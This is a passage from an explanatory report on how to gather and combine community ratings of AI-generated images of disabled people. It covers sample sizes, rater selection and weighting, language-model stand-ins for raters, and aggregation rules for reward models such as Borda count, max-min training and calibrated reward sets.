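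Nobody has measured either spread for these communities. The table assumes that $s_b$ is 0.5 points and $s_e$ is 0.8.

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Variance from differences between raters | Variance from spread within raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.2500 | 0.0021 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.2500 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.0250 | 0.0064 | 0.18 |
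| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.0250 | 0.0021 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.07 |

If one rater gives 300 ratings that average 3, the average for the whole community could be anywhere from about 2 to 4. Ten times as many ratings from the same person would barely narrow that range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how typical that person is. Ten members who rate ten pictures each give a much better estimate with a third as many ratings. Similarly, another thousand comparisons from each of the 18 LIVS annotators would add very little to what we can infer from the dataset about Montréal residents in general.

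Researchers can't estimate $s_b$ from one rater's data. If the lead's 300 ratings average 3.2 with a spread of 0.8, the usual formula gives a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.05. That is the uncertainty in the lead's own average. It is about eleven times too small as an estimate for the community, and no one could tell this from the ratings. The error ranges in the Community Scorer paper have the same limit, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the pictures while keeping the same lead.

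The calculation treats the lead as a randomly chosen member, which is unfair to someone who has spent three months consulting others. The lead's average may well lie closer to the community's than a typical member's does. How much closer is unknown. (If the ratings count because the lead has a mandate, the gap between the lead and the average member isn't an error in the first place.)

### More pictures or more people

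A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 pictures, or 20 people rate each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They used social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety, texts rated for offensiveness, and tweets about jobs, but no ratings of images.

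The researchers wanted to know how many ratings it takes to tell reliably which of two AI models is closer to human judgement. They fitted a simulator to the mix of answers in each dataset, then used it to generate human ratings and answers from two models. The perfect model drew its answers from the same mix as the people, while the worse model's answers were partly noise. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of budget and raters per item, and checked whether a statistical test could separate the two models.

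The results depended heavily on how the models were scored. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common answer for each item matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the share of each answer, so it treats a 55 to 45 split among raters differently from a 95 to 5 split.

| Data | Smallest sufficient budget for accuracy | Raters per item | Smallest sufficient budget for total variation | Raters per item |
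|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |

These figures are for a worse model with 30% noise. For every dataset, at least one scoring method worked with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and almost always with more than ten raters per item. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that about 1,000 annotations can be enough if the developer divides them well. *Forest vs Tree* adds that the custom of collecting three to five labels comes from research on training models and was never meant for evaluating them.

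The advice needs some care because a budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item leaves only eight items. The simulator treats items as interchangeable draws from one distribution, but eight pictures can't cover shops, classrooms, farms and family life. The researchers also didn't collect new ratings to check the simulation, because of the cost.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the budget is too small. The first simulator treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. The follow-up resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On the toxic comments, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot conversations with a smaller difference between the models (20% noise),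 no budget up to 50,000 was enough for accuracy, although one distribution-based measure needed only 2,500. Ignoring who gave each rating leaves out $s_b$, which is the same mistake as calculating a community's standard error from one lead.

However, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that in machine translation, rating $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one rating with two, not with ten or twenty. Translation errors are also closer to matters of fact than a dignified portrayal is, so a second opinion probably adds less when rating translations.

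To train a scorer on a lead's standard, a community organisation needs many different pictures with one rating each, or perhaps two. To learn whether a new generator portrays its members better than the old one, and how far members agree, it would do better with perhaps 20 members rating the same 50 pictures. This advice is an extrapolation from text, and someone should test it on images.

### Which people to ask

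These calculations all assume that the raters are a random sample, in which every member has a known chance of being picked. An organisation with a membership list can draw names from it at random. The size of the community has little effect on precision, so a sample of 100 is almost as precise for 7,500 members as for 600. But the sample represents only the people on the list, and only if most of those picked agree to take part.

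A small random sample can miss a small group. If one member in ten has albinism, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. A stratified sample prevents this by dividing the members into groups and drawing a set number from each. For this reason, Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people for each of DIVE's 30 demographic combinations. Stratifying guarantees places only for groups that somebody thought to list, and the blindness lead would not have listed farmers before visiting them.

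Most studies instead use a convenience sample, made up of whoever is easy to reach. Examples are the younger, employed Nairobi residents at the blindness workshop and the people who sign up for paid tasks on recruitment websites. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Participants at a conference Dai organised were unsure how this pay affects who takes part. Dai still considers opinion polls useful for coarse judgements, and that seems right for image ratings too. A developer learns something if 18 of 20 easily reached community members find a picture insulting, but it is hard to know what to conclude if only 11 do.

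Adding raters doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose 60% of members live in rural areas and would give a set of farming pictures an average of 4.0, while urban members would give them 2.5. The community's average is 3.4. A sample of 100 urban members would give an average of about 2.5, with a standard error of 0.07. A larger urban sample would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be about 0.9 too low.

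Weighting can repair some of this. Suppose 12 urban and 4 rural members take part, and their plain average is 2.9. The organisation gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the community divided by its share of the sample. Each urban rating then counts 0.53 times and each rural one 2.4 times, which brings the average back to 3.4. The weighted average is less precise, because four people now account for most of the total weight. The 16 raters give about as much precision as ten would in a balanced sample.

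Weighting can't help if no rural members came, since there are no ratings to multiply. It also needs reliable figures for the community's make-up, which may not exist for people with low vision in Kenya. Finally, it assumes that the four rural members who came to Nairobi think like those who stayed at home, but people who can travel to a workshop in the capital may well have more in common with its urban participants.

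### Simulated raters

Developers who can't reach enough members could ask a language model to stand in for them. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 people from each group. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

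That is a lower bar than it sounds. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four people's yes-or-no answers typically misses the true share by 25 percentage points. A model that was always wrong by 25 points would do equally well. The difference is that recruiting more people shrinks their error, while asking the model again barely helps. Amin and colleagues express this in a formula for the average squared error of $k$ answers:

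$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

The bias $\mu$ is the average error, $V$ is the variance of a single answer, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between different answers' errors. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse for small or rarely described groups, and they consider people indispensable when participation is itself the goal. A Kenyan organisation for people of short stature meets both conditions.

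The evidence on images is less favourable. For *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 multimodal models to rate the pleasantness of 900 photographs that 822 people had also rated. When the prompt didn't mention age, the models' ratings closely matched people's average ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.89. The researchers then told the models to answer as a younger or an older adult. After controlling for each picture's pleasantness, they found almost no relation between the resulting changes in the models' ratings and the real differences between age groups. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, although noise in the human data would have allowed about 0.60.

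On 54 pleasant pictures with sensitive content, the models' ratings fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale when they answered as older adults, while real older people rated the pictures 0.44 points higher than younger people did. Only 41 of the 822 people were 60 or over, so the size of the human difference is uncertain. The correlations stayed near zero when the researchers widened the older group to people over 50.

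This is a bad sign for community ratings, because a community's ratings are useful mainly where they differ from everyone else's. All of these models would have passed a check against average opinion. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found a related problem when it simulated a test for whether a model can replace a human annotator. A model that ignored the smaller of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group faithfully rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

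Disability personas also fail. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, told recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they had the eyesight of particular people with low vision, and compared the models' reading with those people's test results. The models mostly copied the eye-chart score from their instructions. A simple rule that used the same score predicted the smallest print a person could read at least as well as any of the models did. In another test, Google's model did about as badly as people when photographs were actually blurred, but when Chen only described the blur, it still named 98% to 99% of the objects in clear photographs.

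Chen tested eyesight and hearing, so the results leave open whether a model can predict how blind people want to appear in pictures. The models could often estimate how people would answer, even when the models couldn't answer like those people themselves. This suggests that a developer who wants a model's guess should ask it what the members would think of a picture, as Amin and colleagues did, rather than tell it to pretend to be a member.

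Trusting several models when they agree isn't safe either. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they often agreed on a wrong answer. Correcting the estimates with real answers helped more. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which cut the typical error from 19 percentage points to 13.

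The most promising use of a model is to combine it with a few real raters. The model rates every picture, members rate a small random sample, and the average gap between their ratings on that sample is used to correct the model's overall average. For example, a model might give 300 pictures an average of 3.8. If members rate 30 of those pictures and the model's ratings for them average 0.9 points higher than the members', the corrected average is 2.9. If some groups were more likely to be selected than others, the correction weights their ratings to account for the difference.

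Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, using ratings of how offensive different age groups found online comments. When the language model GPT-5.2 rated the comments in the persona of each group, its error ranges contained the group's true average only 13% of the time, compared with 95% with the correction. The researchers also tried collecting more of the human ratings from groups that the model predicted badly. This slightly improved the estimate for people over 50, but the average error across all age groups was larger than with random sampling.

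A Community Scorer could serve as the model and rate thousands of new pictures by the lead's standard. 20 or 30 members could each rate a few of those pictures to show how far the lead's average is from theirs. The correction applies only to averages, though. It could show that the scorer rates a generator's pictures too high overall, but a filter has to judge one picture at a time, and the correction can't show whether a particular picture of the shopkeeper deserves a 2 or a 4.

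## Combining ratings that disagree

Suppose ten members of the Kenyan blindness organisation rate two generated pictures of the shopkeeper. In picture A she serves customers alone, and in picture B a sighted assistant works beside her. Seven members give A a 4 and B a 3. The other three think A hides the help that real shopkeepers use, so they give A a 1 and B a 5. A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher average rating, 3.6 to 3.1, so which picture ranks higher depends on how the organisation combines the ratings.

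| Rule | Picture A | Picture B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 votes | 3 votes | A |
| Median rating | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average rating | 3.1 | 3.6 | B |
| Rating from the least satisfied group | 1 | 3 | B |

A majority vote counts only which picture each person prefers, while the average also counts how much they prefer it. Choosing B gives the three members 12 more points in total and the seven members 7 fewer, so B has the higher average. Averaging assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which is hard to check. The last rule protects whichever group is worst off.

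A developer can pick one of these rules without noticing. Suppose a scorer built like a Community Scorer learned from all ten members instead of one lead. Its training loss favours accurate probabilities, so for picture A it should learn to assign a probability of 0.7 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 1. If the software outputs the most probable digit, A gets a 4 and B gets a 3. If it outputs the probability-weighted average, A gets 3.1 and B gets 3.6. With a filter threshold of 4, the first version would show users A, which three in ten members consider very poor, and the second would show them neither picture.

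### What one reward model does with pooled comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons, with no record of who made which choice. For pictures A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the ten answers (seven for A, three for B) best when A's reward is ln(7/3), or 0.85, higher than B's. This result does not show that three people see a four-point difference.

Training a generator on this reward can leave the three worse off. Suppose the generator starts by making A and B equally often. With a drift penalty $\beta$ of 1, it ends up making A 70% of the time, which happens to match the vote. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it makes B about once in 4,800 pictures. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on combining human feedback, calls this narrowing "preference collapse".

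When there are more than two pictures, the reward model in effect applies an old voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks options by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. A picture's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another picture:

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq x} P(x \text{ beats } y)$$

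Here $n$ is the number of pictures and $P$ is the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each picture any reward. Real reward models only approximate this.

Now add a dull picture, C, which all ten members rate 2, and then some near copies.

| Pictures in the comparison | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Winner |
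|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| A, B, C and a near copy of C | 0.70 | 0.77 | B |
| The same four and two near copies of B | 0.70 | 0.66 | A |

All ten members prefer B to C, but only seven prefer A to C, so every extra copy of C helps B. In the third row, B wins even though A beats each of the other pictures by seven votes to three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. The three members who prefer B to A get their way in that row only because somebody included a second copy of C. Adding two more copies of B makes B lose again.

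A generator often makes almost the same picture several times from one prompt, so near copies are common in this kind of data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to comparisons between pictures with many near copies, so that another copy hardly changes the rewards. Somebody still has to define which pictures are similar. A general-purpose similarity measure might treat two street scenes as copies if they differ only in a white cane, which may be the difference the community cares about most.

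Siththaranjan and colleagues show how pooling ratings can harm a minority of users with the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises American college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model based on all users' pooled choices, it learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but the students who need the money lose much more than the others gain.

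Training on scores instead of comparisons can avoid this problem. A model that minimises the squared difference between its output and people's scores learns the average score, so it ranks B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. The two approaches agree in some cases, such as when people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every picture. This is least likely when only some pictures are controversial. The community leads had found scores easier to give than comparisons, and protecting minorities is another reason to collect them.

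### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should openly choose the rule for combining feedback. Since the 1950s, social choice theory has studied how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and they think its results would make AI systems fairer and easier for people to accept. They also expect feedback from a wider range of people to catch mistakes that a narrower group would miss.

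A simple proposal adds one step to RLHF. Several people rank the same outputs, a stated rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an output. It then simulates ratings from a representative sample of everyone affected and combines them. For pictures of a small community, this version would have the weaknesses of simulated raters.

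Social choice theory cannot supply a perfect rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can meet all of these requirements:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

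The Borda count breaks the last requirement, which is why copies of C could change the order of A and B. Other rules break a different one. The choice of rule can change the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners.

People may also change their ratings to take advantage of the rule for combining them. If the seven members learn that the organisation will average the scores, they can give B a 1 instead of a 3. B's average then drops from 3.6 to 2.2, and A wins. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a median removes this temptation for anyone who only wants to move the result closer to their own rating. But because the median resists exaggeration, it also ignores how strongly a minority feels. A's median stays at 4 whether the other three members give it a 1 or a 3.

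The right rule also depends on why the ratings count. If they are evidence of a community's standards, Coyne would have the developer keep the share of people on each side. If they count because the raters have authority, majority rule is a reasonable starting point, especially when people vote on many questions and the losers have other chances to win. That argument doesn't hold for the three members if they are outvoted on every picture.

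### Limits that a better rule doesn't remove

A reward model can break even the requirement about unanimous preferences by ranking one picture above another that every rater preferred. Halpern, Micha and colleagues prove that this can happen when the model calculates rewards from a fixed set of features, because the same weights set every picture's reward. If raters favour good lighting in thousands of comparisons, the model may put so much weight on lighting that a well-lit picture with a broken cane beats a darker one that everybody preferred. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

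Another limit is that a single comparison doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one image to another. If half of a group prefers A and half prefers B, everyone may be almost indifferent, or the group may contain two camps that strongly dislike each other's choice. One comparison per person can't distinguish these situations, so it doesn't provide the information needed to apply a rule that protects the worst-off. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough under some further assumptions. It is therefore worth storing an anonymous identifier with each rating, because two answers from the same person reveal much more than two from different people.

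Researchers have also calculated how much satisfaction a method can lose by using only comparisons. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose the picture they like better. When $\eta$ is large, a standard reward model can, in the worst case, lead to a choice with $1/\eta$ of the best achievable average satisfaction or less. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about $2/\eta$ of that best average. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. People who sometimes pick the picture they like less do so mostly when they like the two almost equally, so the split in the votes gives some indication of how strongly they feel, which is lost if they never make mistakes.

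A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches that best possible guarantee. It trains the generator so that no rival generator could beat its pictures in more than half of head-to-head votes, and it doesn't give each picture a reward. When the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the trained generator makes a mixture of all three. But in the shopkeeper example A wins every vote, so the generator would always make A, and the guarantee for average satisfaction wouldn't protect these three members.

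### Methods that keep the disagreement

The smallest change to a reward model is to have it output a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for text, using chatbot answers that some people had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. A model that output a range did so in 13% of cases when answers were judged by the low end of their range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

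For the shopkeeper, judging by the low end of the ratings would favour B, whose lowest rating is 3. It would also flag A as controversial, but wouldn't show who objects to it.

*Max-min training* uses a separate reward for each group and trains the generator to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r_g(x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the generator's mix of pictures and $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). In the shopkeeper example, the result is a mixture. If the generator makes A a fraction $q$ of the time, the seven members' average rating is $3 + q$ and the three members' is $5 - 4q$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $q = 0.4$, where both averages are 3.4.

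Max-min training depends on the groups' scores being comparable. A group that rates every picture harshly will always count as the worst off, and training will follow only its preferences. Here too, raters can gain by exaggerating. If the seven pretend that B deserves a 1, A's share rises from 40% to 57%. Someone also has to choose the groups, and that choice affects the result. If every rater counts as a group, one person who dislikes everything controls the outcome. Max-min training is the same as averaging when all ten raters form one group.

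*Calibrated sets of rewards* avoid the need to define groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight, $\alpha_j$, so that the models split over each pair in the same proportions as people do. If $p(x,y)$ is the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$, training tries to minimise the average of

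$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x) > r_j(y)] - p(x,y)\Big)^2$$

$\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if reward model $j$ scores $x$ higher and 0 otherwise. On the shopkeeper pair, a single reward model that scores A higher has an error of $(1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$. If one model with a weight of 0.7 scores A higher and another with a weight of 0.3 scores B higher, their combined error is 0.

Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one. They fit one reward model to the shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and then readjust the weights. They tested this on four text datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human ratings. Sets of two to four small reward models were better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward model could be, even one that always sided with the majority. The gains tapered off at around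 six models.

The paper suggests using the method for text-to-image generation. For each request, the software would pick a reward model at random, according to the weights, and use the generator trained on it. About 70% of the shopkeeper pictures would then be like A. But the method needs several people's opinions on the same pair, so a single lead's ratings aren't enough.

The method doesn't use identities, and many different populations would produce the same shares, so its reward models need not correspond to any real group of people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also show how to keep extreme views out by removing reward models that disagree with people unusually often. Ignoring a small margin, the strictest cutoff their theorem covers would remove any reward model that disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best one. On the shopkeeper pair, the model that scores A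 higher disagrees with 30% of members and the model that scores B higher disagrees with 70%, so this cutoff would remove the three members' view. A looser cutoff would keep it, but no cutoff based on how often a model disagrees with people can separate dangerous opinions from uncommon ones.

*Reward features* give each person a reward without training a whole model for each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build individual rewards from features that everyone shares:

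$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x)$$

The features $\phi_k$ describe the output and are the same for everyone, while the weights $w_{ik}$ describe what person $i$ cares about. For pictures, one feature might respond to independence and another to realistic assistance. The seven members would put more weight on the first and the three on the second. When a new person joins, the developer can keep the features and estimate only her weights, which takes far fewer ratings than training a new scorer. This work, too, is about language models and text.

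The approach looks attractive for small communities because they could share the work of learning the features. But a person's weights can only reflect what the features measure. If no feature responds to the second step on a folding stool, no set of weights can represent the short-stature lead's objection to the classroom picture.

*Personalised image models* use individual preferences inside the generator, which learns a mix of pictures for each combination of prompt and user rather than one mix for each prompt. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, for example, adapts DPO so that the standard for an acceptable picture depends on the user. This work does use images, and the dataset of 205 people's ratings described earlier was made for it.

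The next table shows what each approach would do in the shopkeeper example if the generator could make only A and B and the drift penalty were very weak.

| Training objective | Pictures like A | Average from the seven | Average from the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward from pooled comparisons | Nearly all | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Average score | Almost none | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Max-min over the two groups | 40% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
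| Calibrated set, used in proportion | 70% | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Personalised generator | All for the seven, none for the three | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Personalisation comes out best in the table only because the table assumes that the ten members are the people viewing the pictures. Community ratings are mostly about how a group appears to other people. An employer who expects blind people to be helpless might give high ratings to pictures of helpless blind people, and a generator personalised to him would supply them. Personalisation would then satisfy every user while still producing the portrayals the community objected to. It makes more sense when members make pictures of themselves.

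### One evaluator per community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* uses separate community scorers, so neither dwarfism organisation has to compromise with the other, and a large organisation can't outvote a small one. The experiments didn't include a scorer trained on all three communities' ratings together, so they don't show that separate scorers work better than a shared one.

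That comparison would be easy to run, and the shared scorer might do well. Pooling the ratings erases differences between communities only if the model isn't told whose rating it is predicting. The scorers' instructions already name the community, so a single model could learn from all the ratings and still predict different ratings for different communities. It would also have nearly three times as much data for learning what a malformed hand looks like. But with so few ratings, it might make little use of the name and learn a blend of the communities' preferences.

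Street Review, a Montréal project, has built something similar for photographs of real streets. Mushkani reports that its model predicts 28 scores for each picture: four criteria for each of six groups of residents, plus four overall scores. The model explained 89% of the variation in ratings of streets it hadn't seen in training. This is encouraging, but a model could do this well by learning which streets everyone likes, without learning how the groups differ. Only 12 people rated the 120 training pictures, so some groups' scores must come from one or two people.

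Separate evaluators avoid the need to reconcile different communities' ratings, but members of the same community still disagree. With a Community Scorer, the lead has to settle these disagreements before rating anything. Suppose seven in ten members prefer image A to image B, but the lead gives A a 2 and B a 4. Nobody can tell from the ratings that most members preferred A, or work out what a different rule would have chosen. The ratings also don't show which rule the lead used, such as averaging the members' views, protecting the minority or following the majority.

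This isn't necessarily worse than voting, because people who talk to each other can ask for a new picture, while a voting rule can choose only among those on offer. The ten members might agree on a picture of the shopkeeper serving a customer while her assistant labels shelves in the background. The lead's broad compromise over rural pictures was of this kind.

Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that separate systems don't suit every use. A group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up and eat at two, but a government that needs one system for the whole country can't do the same. Similarly, Montréal could generate a different picture of a square for each group of residents, but it can build only one version. For such cases, Mushkani recommends reporting results by group and keeping a public record of which criteria people still dispute, instead of averaging out the disagreement.

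Pictures also often show more than one community. One of the test prompts for the dwarfism scorers asks for a person with dwarfism playing wheelchair basketball. Training on an American dwarfism organisation's ratings gives a scorer no particular basis for judging how the picture portrays wheelchair users. Even for pictures of one person with dwarfism, the developer has to choose between the Kenyan and the American scorer if the prompt doesn't mention a country. The two leads rated pictures made from the same test prompts, so comparing their ratings would give a first idea of how often this choice matters.

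If a developer averaged the results from every relevant scorer, a good score from one community could hide a very bad one from another. Requiring each scorer to give at least a 4 would prevent that, but it would also exclude some good pictures. Each existing scorer keeps only 69% to 90% of the good pictures, so two with unrelated mistakes would together keep 48% to 81% of the pictures that both leads like. Neither method would reflect wheelchair users' views, because nobody has built a scorer for them.
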